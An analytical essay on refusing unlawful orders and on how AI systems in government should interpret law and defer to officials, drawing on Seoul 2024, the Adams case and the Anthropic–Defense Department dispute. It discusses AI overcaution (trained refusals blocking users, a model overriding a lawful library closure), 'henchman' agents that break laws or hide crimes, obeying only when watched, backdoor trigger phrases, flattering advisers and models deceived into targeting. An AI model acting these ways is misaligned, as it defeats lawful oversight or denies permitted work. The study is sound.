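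A soldier must immediately refuse a manifestly unlawful order. He does not have to go up the chain of command first. If he obeys, both he and the person who gave the order are responsible.

The rule can fail even in the clearest cases, since most of Calley's men did not refuse, and no court-martial convicted anyone else for the massacre. It also gives almost no help to a soldier whose order is doubtful. No one could have expected members of the California National Guard sent to Los Angeles in June 2025 to know whether the President had met the conditions of the statute, because federal judges disagreed about it for more than a year. Justice Story worried about this kind of dispute in *Martin v. Mott*.

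Courts are unlikely to side with soldiers who defy ordinary orders. In *Feststellung eines Sicherheitsrisikos* (2025), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, ruled against a career soldier in military counterintelligence who was challenging a finding that he was a security risk. He had refused to obey a ban on using the armed forces' messaging app.

### Seoul, December 2024

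South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency, so a soldier who received the first orders might have thought the decision was Yoon's to make. But the constitution also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, and gives him no emergency power over the Assembly. An order to stop the lawmakers from voting was therefore much more obviously illegal than an order to take up positions in Seoul.

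Several officers stopped complying at about that point. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. Kwak did not have his troops do it, and said he thought the order was clearly illegal. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander ordered him to remove lawmakers. Cho asked the commander to reconsider, and told the troops following him not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

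About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

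That seems right, but the rule about manifestly unlawful orders explains only part of what happened. Soldiers had already broken windows to get into the building, and police had blocked its gates. Many of the people involved acted slowly without refusing or objecting. The officers also gave their accounts after Yoon had failed, when they had good reason to stress their reluctance, and Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag out lawmakers. Prosecutors charged Kwak for his part in the operation because he had sent troops to the Assembly.

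### The order to drop the Adams prosecution

The order in the American case was much harder to classify. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery and campaign-finance offences. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting Deputy Attorney General, ordered them to drop the charges in a way that would let the government bring them again later.

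Bove wrote that he had not assessed the strength of the evidence. His reasons for the order were that the timing of the charges made them look improper and that the case was distracting Adams from helping with the administration's immigration policy.

Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, wrote an eight-page letter to the Attorney General, Pam Bondi. She said Adams's lawyers had offered "what amounted to a quid pro quo", his help on immigration in exchange for a dismissal. Adams and Bove both denied this. Sassoon asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would not reconsider. Bove accepted her resignation and transferred the case to the Justice Department's public corruption unit in Washington, where several more lawyers resigned. By 14 February at least seven prosecutors had left. Bove himself then signed the motion to dismiss, along with two other department lawyers.

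Bove had a serious argument. Whether to prosecute is at the Attorney General's discretion, and Bove told Sassoon that she had no authority to put her own view of the Constitution above the policies of an elected president. He would have been right if she had merely thought the case too strong to drop, but she objected that the stated reasons were a pretext for a trade. She also said she could not in good faith present those reasons to a judge. This ground is narrower and stronger, because a lawyer who declines to sign a statement she believes is false leaves her superiors free to find someone who believes it.

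Federal prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop charges. The prosecution and the defence both wanted the charges dropped, so Judge Dale Ho appointed an outside lawyer to advise him. On 2 April 2025 he dismissed the case because a court cannot force the government to prosecute. But he dismissed it permanently, so that the administration could not use the threat of new charges to influence the mayor. He wrote that everything about the request "smacks of a bargain", and found no evidence that the original prosecutors had acted improperly.

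The resignations did not save the prosecution, but they delayed the motion by a few days, forced a senior official to sign it, and gave the public and Judge Ho a detailed account of how it came about. Ho might have reached the same result without them, but he would have known much less about what he was approving. The people who objected suffered for it. Three prosecutors whom the department had put on leave resigned that April, saying the department would take them back only if they admitted wrongdoing.

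### When staff defeat a lawful policy

OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) defends the rule on policy jobs by arguing that a president must be able to carry out the program voters chose without "unaccountable bureaucratic resistance". A president has to delegate power under hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions and cannot check how career staff use it all.

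Some history also supports OPM's position. The reformers who ended the patronage system in 1883 made applicants compete for jobs but left managers mostly free to dismiss people. Federal employees could not appeal a dismissal until the 1940s. About 94% of the comments on the proposed rule opposed it, but commenters are self-selected, so that figure doesn't show who is right.

*Getting a Grip on the System*, a report from the British centre-right think tank Policy Exchange, makes the same complaint. It concludes that ministers' influence over government administration has declined in recent decades and must be restored if voters are to have a real choice.

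James Jeffrey, the American envoy for Syria under President Trump, provided a clear example of such resistance. Trump wanted most US troops out of Syria and had agreed to leave a few hundred. As Jeffrey was leaving his post in 2020, he told the news site Defense One that "we were always playing shell games" to hide how many were there. Keeping troops in Syria may have been wise, but the number was the President's decision, and officials kept him from making it by misleading him.

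Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), compared US procurement officers' work under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Cost overruns were larger when the officer and the president were politically opposed, by about 8% of the average overrun. The economists attribute this mainly to lower morale. If they are right, little of the problem is deliberate sabotage, and making officers easier to dismiss might not improve their morale.

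This evidence counts most heavily against resistance that officials conceal. Jeffrey's shell games would have violated the first step of the German procedure, because he never told the person in charge that he disagreed. A permanent secretary who asks for a direction, or a prosecutor who writes to the Attorney General, gives her superior more information and leaves the decision to him.

Openness is an incomplete test. Some South Korean officers stalled without telling their superiors, and few people would say they should have told Yoon. They had a better justification than Jeffrey because their orders were unlawful, but they had to judge that for themselves within minutes. An official who merely opposes a policy can also persuade herself that it is unlawful.

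OPM's remedy does not distinguish these cases any better. The rule lets managers quickly remove employees who intentionally subvert presidential directives, and some of those employees should be removed. But a manager could use the same power against an employee who openly objects to an illegal order, and that employee could not appeal to an outside board.

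## Whose reading of the law the AI should follow

A soldier or civil servant who refuses an order relies on her own reading of the law and faces the consequences if she is wrong. Anyone who builds an AI system to refuse unlawful orders has to decide in advance whose reading it will use. Even a system meant to defer to officials needs a reading of the law, because it must first determine whether the law leaves the official a choice.

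### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the fullest proposal for such a system. They have in mind AI agents that can do any computer work as well as a human expert. They argue that in government, these agents should serve their principals loyally but refuse to break core laws, such as the central parts of constitutional and criminal law. Programmers would not have to translate the statutes into code, because language models can already read them.

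The alternative is what they call an AI henchman, an agent that is just as loyal but treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal. It would still obey most laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police don't search his car. But it would break a law whenever it could benefit its principal without getting him into trouble. It would have no reason to testify against him for a lighter sentence. It might even hide the crime from him, so that he could truthfully deny knowing about it.

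An AI agent also lacks the fear of prosecution that leads some human officials to refuse unlawful orders. That fear matters more when the person giving the orders is hard to punish. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a president is absolutely immune from prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional authority. The people who carry out his orders do not share that immunity, so the threat of prison still restrains them.

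O'Keefe and colleagues use a prison example to illustrate the problem. A prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden retaliates by forging a note from the prison doctor that tells the pharmacy to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer cannot call back until the next day, and by then his eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf.

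Suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note. The prisoner cannot sue the agent, because the civil rights statute applies only to a "person". The pharmacy staff are not liable either, since the agent deceived them. If the state is immune from lawsuits, as some states largely are, nobody is liable to him.

A legislature could fix part of this by letting the prisoner sue the state, and the article suggests a similar right to sue the federal government. But damages would not restore his sight, which is the better argument for building the refusal into the agent. Even with that refusal built in, an AI system running the pharmacy could stop the medicine if a human warden forged the note, because even a perfect reading of the Constitution would not reveal the forgery.

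O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, are unsure which laws an agent should follow, and they think that obeying every minor rule might be too burdensome. They accept that a law-following agent could help with immoral conduct, since much of it is legal. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably obey any set of rules. They note that training could fail because an agent might obey the law only while people were watching it, or might contain a backdoor that let a user switch off the constraint with a secret phrase.

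### A payment of zero

Suppose a statute says the Secretary of Agriculture "shall pay relief to each farm that loses its crop to a flood, in such amount as he considers appropriate". The Secretary thinks large farms can look after themselves. He tells an AI system to enter a payment of zero for every farm over 1,000 acres.

If the Secretary may choose zero, the choice is discretionary, and the system should enter the zeros even if they seem mean. If "shall pay" means that each farm must get something, he is breaking a duty. Suppose also that the flood fund is full, and that an appeals court once let an official pay nothing under a similarly worded hurricane law, but only because the money had run out. The executive branch's lawyers have advised that the Secretary may choose any amount, including zero. The system could take its reading of the statute from any of four authorities.

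| Authority | Reading of the statute | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own judgment | A payment of nothing is not a payment | Refuses to enter the zeros |
| Its prediction of what a court would hold | Zero is probably lawful only when the fund runs short | Refuses now, but would enter them if the fund ran out |
| The executive's official interpretation | Any amount is lawful | Enters the zeros |
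| A designated outside body | No ruling yet | Holds the entries and asks for a ruling |

Even if the system refuses, the farmers don't get any money. A law-following agent declines to act unlawfully, but it does not take over the Secretary's job and pay the farmers itself. They would still have to ask a court to make him pay.

### The system's own judgment

A system that relies on its own reading of the law can answer any legal question immediately, including ones no court has considered. It also doesn't need the approval of the officials it is supposed to restrain.

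But O'Keefe and colleagues worry that such a system might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. A civil servant with eccentric views about the Constitution affects only her own work, while a model with the same views could affect every office that uses it. The model's readings might also change over time. If the department bought a new version that took "shall pay" less literally, large farms would lose their relief even though no legislator or judge had changed the law.

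It is also hard to tell whether a system has honestly tried to find the best reading or has rationalized what its principal wants, because the citations can be the same either way.

Another reason the authors prefer law to ethical values as a constraint on agents is that AI companies would otherwise choose the values. They give the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, apparently because it had been tuned to show a range of people. They also quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has called AI developers a "very narrow slice of the global population". Elected legislatures, by contrast, pass statutes, and courts settle disputes about them.

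That is a good reason to prefer law, but the developer still has influence. Training also shapes how a system reads statutes, for example how much weight it gives to a law's purpose when the words are unclear. Under this approach, "the system's own judgment" is partly the judgment of the people who trained it, whom voters cannot remove.

### Predicting what a court would hold

Relying on predictions of what a court would hold reduces the company's influence over how the system reads the law, because it ties the system to a human authority outside the company. It also discourages strange readings, since a judge would probably reject them.

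O'Keefe and colleagues would not let a system's prediction take into account that it could bribe or intimidate a judge, illegally hide evidence, lie under oath or persuade the president to issue a pardon. Any of these might change what happens to the principal, but none of them makes his conduct legal. A bribed judge's ruling isn't evidence of what the statute means, and a pardon spares someone punishment without making what he did lawful. If concealment counted, a system could make almost any act "lawful" by getting better at destroying records, so even a henchman would pass the test.

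Federal judges already make predictions under a similar restriction. When a case depends on state law that the state's courts haven't settled, a federal judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule, which lawyers call an "*Erie* guess." She can study that court's past reasoning but cannot base her guess on a rumor that its swing justice takes bribes.

When judging whether an act is legal, the system should also ignore lawful obstacles to a lawsuit, since a court that declines to hear a case has not necessarily found the act legal. It should ask what an honest judge who knew the facts would hold if she reached the issue.

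The question of whose reading to follow is hardest where courts rarely rule. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a legal scholar, Trevor Morrison, on executive-branch questions that are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", meaning in a form that a court could decide. An AI can imagine a judge with power to decide such a question, but if there are few past rulings it has to work mostly from the statute's text, and its prediction of the ruling is little more than its own judgment. Predicting how a court would rule therefore works well for taxes and benefits, on which there are thousands of rulings, and badly for secret intelligence work.

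### The executive's official interpretation

The president can adopt interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch. He usually delegates this power to the Attorney General, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department. An AI that followed OLC would give the same answer in every department, even on questions that no judge will hear.

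The danger is that the executive would be approving its own actions. In the flood case, the Secretary's instruction and the opinion that makes it lawful both come from people who answer to the President. Lawfare's research agenda lists the growing use of OLC opinions to "effectively immunize legally dubious actions" as one worrying trend. It asks whether reforms are needed to stop biased opinions from enabling harmful uses of AI, and which reforms the Constitution would allow.

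A dubious OLC opinion is less dangerous when people have to carry it out, because some of them will doubt it and a few may resign or tell a reporter. An AI system that treated every OLC opinion as law would apply a bad one everywhere on the day it appeared.

The AI should still consider the executive's reading. In Sarah Kadrie's case, two Secretaries of the Interior reached opposite conclusions about an unclear statute, and the Court left the second one's decision in place. An elected administration has a better claim to settle that kind of doubt than a software company. A reasonable compromise would let an official opinion settle a truly doubtful question, but not override a plain statute or a court's ruling on the same point. Under that rule, the system would enter the zeros only if it found the flood statute unclear after considering the hurricane case.

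### The President's authority to interpret the law

If Congress required every AI agent in the executive branch to be law-following, an agent would eventually reject an interpretation the President had adopted. His lawyers could argue that the Constitution makes him responsible for executing the laws, that he has to interpret them to do so, and that Congress may not give an AI agent in his own branch final authority to reject his interpretation.

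O'Keefe and colleagues list this as an open question. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are "good arguments" that the requirement would be constitutional, but they don't set them out. They want the case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

Some of those arguments appear in older law. Kendall's lawyers also relied on the President's duty to execute the laws, and the Court rejected their argument. Congress already protects most federal employees who refuse to break the law, and soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, so a subordinate's refusal would not be new. Congress also controls federal spending, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that it fund AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The condition would apply to the tools the President buys, so he could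 still have a person carry out his reading of a statute.

The last argument weakens as agencies replace their staff with AI. If nobody at the Agriculture Department could process a grant by hand, the system's refusal would be close to a veto. Congress probably cannot use such conditions to take over powers that the Constitution gives the President alone, such as the power to pardon. The requirement is much easier to defend if agents refuse only what a statute plainly forbids or a court has already ruled out than if they must prefer their own reading to the President's whenever the law is unclear.

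### A designated outside body

Congress could instead have someone outside both the executive branch and the AI company decide disputed questions. A federal court is the natural candidate, but relying on one creates a new concentration of power.

When a judge misreads a statute today, the mistake usually spreads slowly. Other judges can disagree, as the D.C. and Fourth Circuits did over the 90-day deadline for Medicare appeals. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changed the behavior of every law-following agent in the country. Even an honest judge's unusual legal philosophy would then have enormous effects, and people would put heavy pressure on the courts to rule their way.

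They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents first to a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases. Random selection would make it harder for a litigant to pick a friendly judge, and a panel is less likely than one judge to adopt an eccentric view. But two or three people could still steer every system at once. It would help to delay a ruling's effect on agents elsewhere until a higher court had reviewed it, at least when waiting would do little harm.

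Speed is a harder problem. Federal courts decide disputes between parties and do not give advice, so the agriculture system could not just send the panel a question. Someone would have to sue, and the farmers would wait for their money until the case was decided. An advisory office could answer within hours, but whoever appointed its members would have the influence that the design was supposed to spread out.

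### How sure the system should be

All four approaches leave some doubt, since the system may think a court would probably reject the zeros without being certain. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't refuse everything that might be unlawful, because the law is often unclear, nobody expects perfect compliance with every rule, and legal systems need some disobedience to develop. The last reason is weak for government agents, since when an official breaks a rule to test it, someone else usually bears the consequences.

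One way to set the threshold is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an instruction is unlawful, *H* the harm of carrying it out if it is unlawful, and *C* the harm of refusing it if it is lawful. Refusal does less expected harm when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should refuse when the instruction is more likely than not to be unlawful. For the flood payments, the threshold should probably be higher, because a court can order the Secretary to pay a farmer later, while a mistaken refusal takes away a choice that Congress gave him. If the mistaken refusal is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. A system that put the chance of illegality at 70% should then enter the zeros and tell the Secretary about its doubts.

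Stopping the prisoner's medicine is different because blindness is permanent. If wrongly stopping it would be nine times as bad as wrongly refusing to stop it, the system should refuse once the chance that stopping it is illegal passes 10%.

One difficulty with the formula is that someone has to put numbers on the harms. If the system chose them itself, it would be applying its own values in the name of law, which the proposal is meant to avoid. It would be better for a legislature to set thresholds for broad types of action, with lower ones for physical injury, detention and other harms that a later ruling cannot repair. The probabilities may also be wrong, and if thousands of offices use the same model, they will all make the same mistake.

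A system can often avoid the choice between obeying and refusing by asking a lawyer. The authors expect agents to do this in hard cases, but not for every legal question, since that would cancel much of the efficiency gain. They also quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, that military AI systems could sit out an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Sitting out is safest when people can do the work themselves, because otherwise a system that stops working favors whichever side needs it less.

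### Approval by Congress

The question of who decides what is lawful has already come up between the government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) recounts how the dispute drew attention to contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model. Such a clause settles little unless it also specifies whose view of the law counts.

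O'Keefe now concedes that law-following agents would not be enough even if everyone agreed on what the law meant, because the law has gaps, clever systems will find them, and using a gap is legal by definition. He imagines a system that combines purchased data, security-camera footage and mortgage applications to find thousands of unnoticed crimes, then decides which to recommend for prosecution. Even if it collected all this information lawfully, a government could use it to examine its opponents closely while ignoring its allies, and defendants find it very hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

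He therefore wants Congress to approve the deployments most open to abuse, much as the Senate confirms the heads of departments. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. The process would work as follows:

1. Congress passes a law that forbids the executive to use AI for these purposes without permission. Narrow AI systems, and the testing of new ones, would be exempt.
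2. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for a particular system, with its safeguards, test results, authorized users and permitted uses.
3. The two branches negotiate changes, and Congress passes an ordinary law that permits that system. The law can also say which later modifications are allowed and when the permission expires.
4. Federal employees and vendors who willfully deploy a system without permission face civil and criminal penalties.

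In Lawfare's agenda, O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter treat this idea as a question and ask how Congress could make informed judgments about such systems. O'Keefe's answer is a new expert office that Congress alone would control, with separate staff for the majority and the minority.

A permission law could also specify whose reading of the law each system should follow. A system that handles tax audits might follow predictions of how courts would rule, because there are so many past tax rulings to learn from. A system used for domestic military operations might have to stop and refer any doubtful order to a person the law names.

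The strongest objection, which O'Keefe raises himself, is that Congress is gridlocked and polarized, so his plan might cripple the government's ability to use AI. Because his default rule is a ban, a deadlocked Congress would leave these systems banned without ever voting on them individually. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the government may need capable AI to oversee the systems private companies build, and that it will come under pressure to keep up with foreign rivals. O'Keefe replies that transforming the executive branch without closer oversight by Congress would almost certainly be disastrous, and that his plan would leave many agencies untouched.

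His reply is persuasive for prosecutions and domestic troops, where a delay means people keep doing work they already do. It is less persuasive for defending government networks against AI-driven attacks, where human staff may be too slow. The plan could also fail without gridlock, because a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve whatever he asked for, and a statute would then authorize the system.

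## How much room to leave for the officeholder's choices

Even if a law settled which AI systems the government may use and whose reading of the law they follow, an official with a real choice could understand the law perfectly and still choose badly. One view is that the system should carry out every lawful instruction. Another is that it should do so except for a short list of things it must never help with, to stop officials from putting themselves beyond anyone's control. Some scholars fear obedience itself, because government has always depended partly on staff who were slow or hard to direct.

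### The "all lawful uses" dispute

In 2025 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to accept the first view as a contract term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a person deciding.

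In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he is right about surveillance, some uses are lawful only because no legislator foresaw them.

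On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formally made the designation on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

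The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. She added that the department could still choose another vendor.

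The other statute covers manipulation by "any person". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed. The majority did not require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required it, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

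Both rulings still stood in late November 2026. Lin's order permanently blocks the first designation, but the second lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the court had not ruled, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case. The department has not waited for a final decision to replace Claude in classified work. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)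 reported that the replacement was nearly finished.

The litigation mixed up two kinds of limit. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a promise in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the department used Claude. The restrictions Katsas described are trained into the model, which may decline a task even if the contract allows it. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

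A buyer can read a contractual limit before signing and go elsewhere, but a mid-operation refusal may come as a surprise when there is no time to switch. Katsas's concern about this is reasonable, though the natural remedy is to test for refusals and disclose them before anyone relies on the system. His reading of the statute is also broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, asks whether a logistics company would now be a supply chain risk if it declined to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

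### The democratic case for deference

Hegseth was defending a serious principle, whatever one thinks of the designation. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

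The principle applies well beyond the military. Suppose a mayor wins an election after promising to close the libraries on Mondays to save money, and the AI system that runs the schedules refuses to make the change because closures hurt children's reading. Even if the system is right about reading, it has overridden a decision that belonged to the voters. They can vote out the mayor at the next election, but not the model or the people who trained it. And because a few companies supply thousands of offices, a refusal trained into one model can have the effect of a law without any legislature having passed it.

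A company has a particularly weak case for approving individual decisions. Requiring a commander to phone a supplier during an operation, for example, would be hard to defend. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its two limits. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

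The usual reply, that a company may choose what to sell and the government may buy from someone else, gets weaker as developers adopt similar terms. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors, but Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's defense contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's published principles nevertheless say that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

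Making suppliers afraid to set limits also has a downside. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company could keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The democratic case has limits. Voters give an officeholder the powers of her office, and other elected officials wrote the statutes that define those powers. Electing a county clerk doesn't authorize her to refuse to record her opponents' deeds. The case also depends on voters being able to remove an officeholder later, so it can't justify helping her prevent them from doing so.

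### Limits on taking power

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from that last problem. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants offers no protection if the user is staging a coup. Forethought therefore wants general-purpose models in government to have a minimal set of limits with broad public support, such as a rule against helping to overthrow a civilian government. A somewhat wider rule would forbid them to help undermine the constitutional order, though Forethought concedes that this would be difficult to assess. It worries about models that refuse too much, and about democracies whose rules slow them down and let foreign rivals get ahead.

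Anthropic and OpenAI have written limits of this general kind into the documents that guide their models' behavior, called Claude's constitution and the Model Spec respectively. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the D.C. Circuit that training on the constitution makes Claude follow principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Forethought says such documents still need meaningful guidance on government work.

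A ban on a type of use applies no matter who gives the order or why. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software or turn drones into weapons, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Such bans are fairly easy to apply, but they block some proper uses. A rule against taking power illegitimately addresses the danger more directly, but it requires someone to judge what an official is trying to do.

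Suppose a governor asks an AI for a plan to win enough seats to repeal his term limit. He wants more power, but voters and legislators can still say no. If he asks for a plan to detain legislators before the vote, he is trying to take away their ability to say no, and the AI should refuse, as Kwak did in Seoul. A request to redraw electoral districts so that his party keeps its majority with a minority of the votes is much harder to judge. Redrawing them this way makes voters less able to remove him, but it is lawful in many states, and an AI that refused would be replacing the state's law with its developer's idea of fairness.

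It would be better to keep the model's own rule narrow and rely on other controls for the rest. Several of Forethought's proposals don't require a machine to judge anyone's purposes. A law could require more than one person to authorize the use of autonomous weapons, limit the force any one person commands, or prevent weapons from working in certain places. It could also require agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Forethought thinks companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

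Even a good rule against coups would miss most abuse of discretion. An official who denies a critic a permit in retaliation breaks the law but does not threaten the constitutional order.

### Rozenshtein's case for friction

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues that obedient AI could transform the presidency without a coup. He begins with the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. No president has managed to control all of the executive branch's nearly three million employees. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

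Developers could train an AI model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicted his views on almost anything. Rozenshtein calls this model TrumpGPT. Agencies could check every memo against it, and the president would in effect have opinions on matters he had never thought about, such as wetland permits and organic labels.

Rozenshtein's most troubling example involves only lawful instructions. Congress sets harsh penalties partly because it expects officials to pursue serious cases and let minor ones go. If a president ordered a system to find everyone who had overstayed a visa and start proceedings against each of them, every case might be legally sound, but the total punishment would far exceed what Congress had in mind. A system that complied with all lawful instructions would still carry out the order.

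The Supreme Court leaves enforcement choices alone partly because agencies lack the staff to pursue everyone. If a machine can pursue everyone, that reason is weaker, and somebody has to choose leniency as a policy and defend it.

Rozenshtein regards a government in which every decision matches the president's preferences as the theory's "absurd, yet logical, conclusion", and suggests that bureaucratic friction may be protecting the country from tyranny. He recognizes that TrumpGPT looks democratic. The Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation, so such a government might seem perfectly accountable.

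He is right that an AI system's deference is worth more to an official than that of staff, who comply late, partly or not at all. But this friction is a poor check because it also hampers lawful orders, such as those in Truman's joke or Trump's orders on troops in Syria. No one would deliberately design a system to lose memos. Agencies can choose to keep the useful parts of friction, which are candid disagreement, time to reconsider before something irreversible happens, and the need to persuade several people.

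Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days, require people to take part in critical decisions, or create an independent inspector general for AI. He doubts that these would be easy, because a president can veto limits on presidential power and human reviewers may approve whatever they see.

DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that Rozenshtein focuses on the wrong end of the hierarchy, and that the larger change will come from a single model that advises the president. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. If the model also tended to tell him what he wanted to hear, it could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

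DiNapoli's point affects how much latitude a system should give. A model that flatters a president while he is deciding can do great harm even if he never gives it an instruction it should refuse. Frank advice does not limit an officeholder's choice, so a system that will carry out her decision can still tell her beforehand that it looks like a mistake.

### Do the judges' reasons apply to an AI?

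Some of the reasons courts leave choices to officials depend on facts about courts, and an AI system inside an office is in a different position.

Judges defer to the FDA on drug safety because they know less about it. A capable model may know as much pharmacology as the agency's staff, so this reason is weaker for an AI than for a court. But knowing the science does not settle how much risk patients should accept in return for faster approval, and the statute gives that judgment to the agency. An AI that knows more than the official should tell her what it knows and leave the decision to her.

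Judges also see little of what officials do. The census plaintiffs needed a lawsuit to learn what an AI system drafting the Commerce Secretary's letters might have seen as it happened. But a judge hears both sides, and witnesses who lie to her can go to prison. An AI system may hear only from the person giving the instruction, who also controls what is in the files. NDTV describes a test in which models became more willing to mark military targets when researchers falsely told them the exercise was a video game.

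An incomplete file can mislead a system the other way too, if an official explained her reasons in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Motives are hard to establish even with a good file. Lin and the D.C. Circuit worked from the same basic facts and record, but Lin found that the government had retaliated against a critic, while the appeals court found "no causal connection" between the criticism and the designation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. An AI system probably shouldn't be certain about an official's motives.

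Democratic accountability gives an AI more reason to defer to officials than it gives a court, because federal judges are chosen by a president and the Senate, while no public body appoints an AI. But accountability also depends on people finding out what officials did, and an accurate record kept by the AI makes that easier.

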